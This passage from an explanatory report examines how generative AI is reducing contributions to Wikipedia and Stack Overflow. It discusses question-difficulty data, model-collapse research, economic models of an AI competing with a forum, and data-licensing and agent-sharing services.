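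The Foundation's targets suggest how large the burden is, but not how much it costs. Datta reports that the Foundation wants its engineers to spend 50% less time fighting scrapers, and wants spare capacity so people can still load popular images when crawler traffic is heavy. It also wants to move more commercial bots to Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service it launched in 2021.

Anyone may still copy Wikipedia's articles for free, but Enterprise customers pay for fast, reliable and well-formatted access. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that the Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows access for some scrapers. In June 2026, Enterprise raised one of its free limits from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month, so small users can get more without paying, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026).

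According to figures Henner cites, Enterprise earned $3.4 million in the 2023–24 financial year, or 1.8% of the Foundation's revenue. This implies total revenue of about $190 million, almost all of it from individual donations. If donations fell by 8% along with page views, the Foundation would lose about $15 million a year, more than four times what Enterprise earned. Donations might fall by less, since regular donors may also be the most loyal readers.

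Money can pay for servers and engineers, but it cannot easily replace volunteer editors. Enterprise's revenue works out to about $12 a year for each of Wikipedia's 273,000 editors. It could fund recruitment and better editing tools, and Henner suggests considering paying for some kinds of work, which he admits is controversial. Even a much larger Enterprise would depend on volunteers, because its customers are paying for articles that volunteers keep accurate and up to date.

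### Why Wikipedia has held up better than Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions since ChatGPT's release, while the number of edits on the Wikimedia Foundation's projects has hardly changed. No study has directly tested why the two differ, so the explanations are partly inference.

The most likely reason is that Wikipedia's editors don't depend on readers' questions. An article still needs updating after an election, no matter how many people ask a chatbot about the result.

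Wikipedia's range of subjects probably helped too. Villa found the largest losses in mathematics, science and technology, the subjects closest to Stack Overflow's, and Wikipedia covers many others. People may also want a source they can check. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla and colleagues which found that Wikipedia seemed unaffected in 2023, perhaps because a model that invents facts cannot replace an authoritative source. That advantage may shrink as models become more accurate. Reeves and colleagues wonder whether ties between editors also protect Wikipedia, as social ties may have protected Reddit's programming communities, but they did not test this.

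Wikipedia may also be declining more slowly. Experienced editors can keep the number of edits level for years while fewer newcomers arrive, so the shortage would become visible only as those editors stop editing.

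## Whether AI depletes the knowledge it learns from

The loss of Stack Overflow's questions would matter less if only routine ones had disappeared, since the archive already answers most of those. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of questions disappeared first, sorting them by difficulty and by how much the site already had on the subject.

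### Easy questions went first

The data run from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after, ending on November 30, 2025. To measure difficulty, the researchers drew 30 Python questions a day, 54,600 in all, and had an open-source LLM label each one basic, intermediate or advanced. Four trained people rated 324 questions to check the labels, and the researchers kept the 124 on which all four agreed.

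Basic questions' share of the sample fell from an average of about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release. The share of intermediate questions fell from about 53% to 35%, while that of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers could check the LLM only on the clearest cases, the 38% of questions on which the four raters agreed. They also measured the complexity of the code in the questions by counting its branches and loops, a standard method. Across 13 programming languages, complexity ended up about 4.9% above its earlier trend. Difficulty as labeled by the LLM rose far more, perhaps because a question can be hard without containing complicated code.

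To estimate how much material already existed on a subject, Han and colleagues ranked the tags on Python questions by how often people had used them before ChatGPT's release. They called the top fifth data-rich and the bottom fifth data-scarce. After the release, data-rich tags lost share while data-scarce tags gained it. One data-scarce tag, for OpenAI's programming interface, rose from 0.008% to 0.150%. A similar analysis of topics found no such shift between 2019 and 2022.

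The researchers also conclude that the fall in easy questions was concentrated in data-rich subjects, but the evidence for this is weak. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions steepened by nearly the same amount for data-rich tags (0.13 percentage points) and data-scarce ones (0.11). Only the data-rich figure was statistically significant, probably because the data-scarce estimate is noisier, as those tags account for about 0.2% of all tag use. A comparison of 30 programming languages gives better support for the role of existing data. Languages with more questions before ChatGPT tended to decline faster, although earlier volume explained only 23% of the variation.

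The difficulty results are all shares, and a share can rise while the number of questions falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the Python shares applied to every question on the site. Using KIberblick's monthly counts, Stack Overflow would have received about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 (15% of 109,120) and about 2,200 in December 2025 (53.8% of 4,166), a fall of 86% even though their share more than tripled. Basic questions would have fallen by 99%, from about 36,500 to 280.

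Other languages surely had a different mix, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were advanced, that would still be 94% below 16,400. Han and colleagues' claim that complex knowledge "persists" is therefore true only of its share of questions, because programmers stopped posting most of their hard problems too.

### Does AI run short of training data?

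Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues base their warning about future models partly on model collapse. They compare training an LLM on LLM-written text to making a photocopy of a photocopy.

The best-known evidence for model collapse is an experiment that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models gradually lost rare content and eventually produced nonsense. But the damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

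Another 2024 study, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compared models whose training data was replaced in each round with models whose training data accumulated. When each new model learned from all the earlier human and synthetic text, its errors stayed within a fixed limit instead of growing with every round. AI companies are closer to the second case, since they still have the old Stack Overflow archive and can filter what they add to it, so a shrinking forum need not lead to model collapse.

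Some theorists are still worried. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describe a social dilemma in which each person gains by using AI but widespread use makes later AI models worse. The harm in their analysis depends partly on how severe collapse is, so their analysis can't establish whether collapse is happening.

A more basic problem is that neither old answers nor synthetic text contains a change that a library's developers will make next month. Someone has to discover and record the change, or the AI has to find it some other way.

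So far, the shortage of new questions hasn't stopped AI from getting much better at programming. In 2022, ChatGPT could explain an error or write a short piece of code. In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) wrote that anyone who can describe software in plain language can now ship it. The share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Models might have improved faster with more new questions to learn from, but it is hard to argue that their progress depended on those questions.

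AI companies have several other sources to train on:

- **Code and documentation.** Public code shows how programmers use a library, and its documentation describes what the library is supposed to do. Many Stack Overflow answers drew on the same material.
- **Automatically checked tasks.** A model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. This needs no human answer, though someone has to design the tasks, and a program can pass its tests and still be badly designed.
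- **Users' conversations.** Companies can also learn from the records of their users' coding sessions.

Outsiders cannot tell how much each source contributes. Han and colleagues note that the last major models with openly described training data were trained partly on Stack Exchange posts, but the leading companies have since stopped publishing such details.

The argument that AI depletes the knowledge it learns from is strongest for libraries and languages too new or too rare to have a public archive. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs did worse on niche programming languages. In *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, Velosa gives a more recent example from his own work as a developer. A coding agent struggled for fifteen minutes with an outdated way of connecting to a database through the tool Prisma, even though someone had solved the problem on GitHub three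 weeks earlier.

This is only one anecdote, and it supports both sides. The model's knowledge was out of date, which is consistent with the starvation argument. But the answer was public, and the agent could have searched for it. When nobody has published an answer, an agent can still read the library's code and try things until something works. Many agents would probably repeat the same work, but that is a smaller problem than being unable to find an answer at all. A missing public answer would matter more for closed software that an agent can't inspect or test.

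### A model of an AI and the forum it learns from

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, built a mathematical model of this competition. It begins with a new topic on which the AI has no data. In each round, people take their questions either to the AI or to a forum. Forum questions create data for the AI, while conversations with the AI create none:

D(next round) = D + (1 − p)

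Here D is the data so far and p is the share of people who use the AI. The AI's accuracy, a(D), rises with the data. The forum always gives its users the same benefit, w. If the AI answers everyone, its share of users is

p = e^(β·a(D)) / (e^(β·a(D)) + e^(β·w))

A higher β means that people respond more strongly to differences in quality. In their example, a(D) = 1 − e^(−0.3D), w = 0.5 and β = 10. Running the equations forward for ten rounds gives these results:

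| Round | AI's accuracy | Share using the AI | New data from the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 59% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 88% | 0.12 |

The AI cuts off most of its own supply of data, and its progress slows, but it never gets worse. Users' total benefit over the ten rounds is also higher, at about 5.7 compared with 5.0 if they had only the forum.

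Taitler and Ben-Porat calculate that if the AI refuses to answer anyone for the first four rounds, the company's revenue rises by about 5% and users' total benefit by about 8%, because the forum builds up more data and the AI is more accurate from then on. They therefore suggest that AI companies could sometimes hold back from answering questions on new topics. But their model includes only one AI, and a company with competitors would probably find this hard because people it turned away could ask another chatbot.

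Two other assumptions probably make the model understate the harm: the forum stays equally useful even when almost nobody visits, and old data never goes out of date. The assumption that the AI cannot learn from code, documentation, tests or its own users pushes the result the other way, because real systems depend far less on the forum.

An earlier model by the same researchers does not assume a stable forum. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) assume that the forum becomes less useful as people leave and that the AI becomes outdated until its owner retrains it. They prove that people can end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. The title refers to a traffic paradox in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

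In their example, a forum that everyone uses gives a benefit of 1 per round. A freshly trained AI gives 3, but this halves every round without retraining. If the company trains only once, users' total benefit is higher than it would have been with the forum for six rounds, and lower after that. They can't easily return to the forum, because it isn't much use with so few people on it.

Whether this happens depends on the company's incentives. In the same example, the company profits most by retraining in seven of the twenty rounds, which leaves users better off than with the forum alone. The paradox appears in other cases, where a company can keep its users without updating the AI much. That seems unlikely while several companies compete to release better AI, but it could become a problem if one came to dominate. Even then, the cause would be too little retraining rather than a lack of data,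 because in this model retraining restores the AI to full quality no matter how empty the forum is.

### What the public loses when answers are private

The public can be worse off even if AI keeps improving. Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand programmers the same insecure fix. On Stack Overflow, one expert could point out the mistake under the answer, and every later reader would see the warning. Chatbot conversations are private, so the expert never sees the mistake. The company running the chatbot might notice a pattern in its records, but nobody outside the company can check them.

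Researchers also lose a source of data on what programmers struggle with. Han and colleagues could study this because anyone can download Stack Overflow's posts, but outsiders have no comparable record of the questions people now ask chatbots.

Private records also put newcomers at a disadvantage, since they have no users to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues feared that OpenAI's early lead would compound, but OpenAI now has strong rivals. Velosa notes, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all investing heavily in keeping coding agents within their own products. The more realistic worry is therefore that a few established companies will dominate, rather than just one.

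### Stack Overflow's reply

Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community answered the company's critics on October 29, 2026, in a post called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the passage that Slashdot quotes, the executive argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. Developers may get an answer from an AI tool, but someone may have first shared it on Stack Overflow.

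This is a fair point about the archive, which still exists and helps people indirectly, but it doesn't address where new answers will come from. The executive adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and visiting the site to verify what AI tells them. A larger share of advanced questions would fit what Han and colleagues found, but the number of questions of all kinds has collapsed. The claim also comes from the company's own survey, which probably reaches people who still have some connection to the site. The survey received 30,903 responses this year, about a third as many as in 2023 (Stack Overflow, 2026).

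Stack Overflow now earns money in other ways, including licensing its data to AI developers. Volunteers wrote that data under a Creative Commons license, which co-founder Jeff Atwood calls a "bedrock Creative Commons license" in his Coding Horror post *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*. Anyone can reuse the answers if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms, so customers are probably paying mainly for convenient access and legal certainty. Wikimedia Enterprise's customers similarly pay for reliable access to free articles.

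In 2024, some Stack Overflow contributors objected to the use of their posts for AI. The company responded that contributions are licensed to it permanently, and chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds", according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. That is a tiny share of the site's 100 million users, but the protest could matter more if it included some of the few people who wrote many of the answers.

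Licensing could help renew the commons if the income funded efforts that brought contributors back. There is little sign of this so far. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has kept falling sharply since the site made its agreement with OpenAI in 2024. For now, licensees are mostly paying for the existing archive, which will become less valuable as it ages.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) proposes a different arrangement, without payment. An AI company submits questions that its model struggles with, and the forum chooses which to publish. This could bring back some of the hard questions that people now ask in private. In simulations with Stack Exchange data, however, the questions that would help the AI most were often not the ones that would attract the most readers. Both sides could still gain in the simulations, but these can't show whether volunteers would want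 to answer questions from an AI company.

In June 2026, Stack Overflow launched a beta of Stack Overflow for Agents, a more ambitious project in which AI agents share solutions with each other. The company gives the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes working around a software change, even though an agent in London solved the same problem five minutes earlier. On the new service, an agent first searches for an existing solution. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and is supposed to show it to its human owner before publishing. Other agents then report whether the solution worked for them. These reports earn reputation, which counts toward the owner's standing on the site.

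This could renew the commons in a way that licensing can't, because it would record new fixes that otherwise disappear when a session ends. But Velosa points out that agents report on their own success and can be wrong about it. An AI company that runs tests on the finished code has a more reliable signal of whether it works.

Stack Overflow also promotes the service to AI companies as a source of training data, so it may be building a new archive to sell. Whether the public benefits depends largely on the license. Velosa says that the agents' posts lack the Creative Commons license that lets people copy the original site's whole collection of answers. If so, people might be able to read the new posts but not keep a copy of them all. The site's volunteers were hostile when the service launched. When Velosa wrote, the announcement on their discussion forum had a score of −48, and all twelve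 replies were critical.

Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the maker of the Firefox browser, is building a rival called cq. InfoQ (2026) notes that cq is open source, so other organizations can run it themselves. According to *cq exchange*, it has a public commons as well as private spaces where a company's agents can share what they learn. Companies would have reason to keep their most useful fixes in the private spaces, so cq will need to give them a reason to share them publicly.
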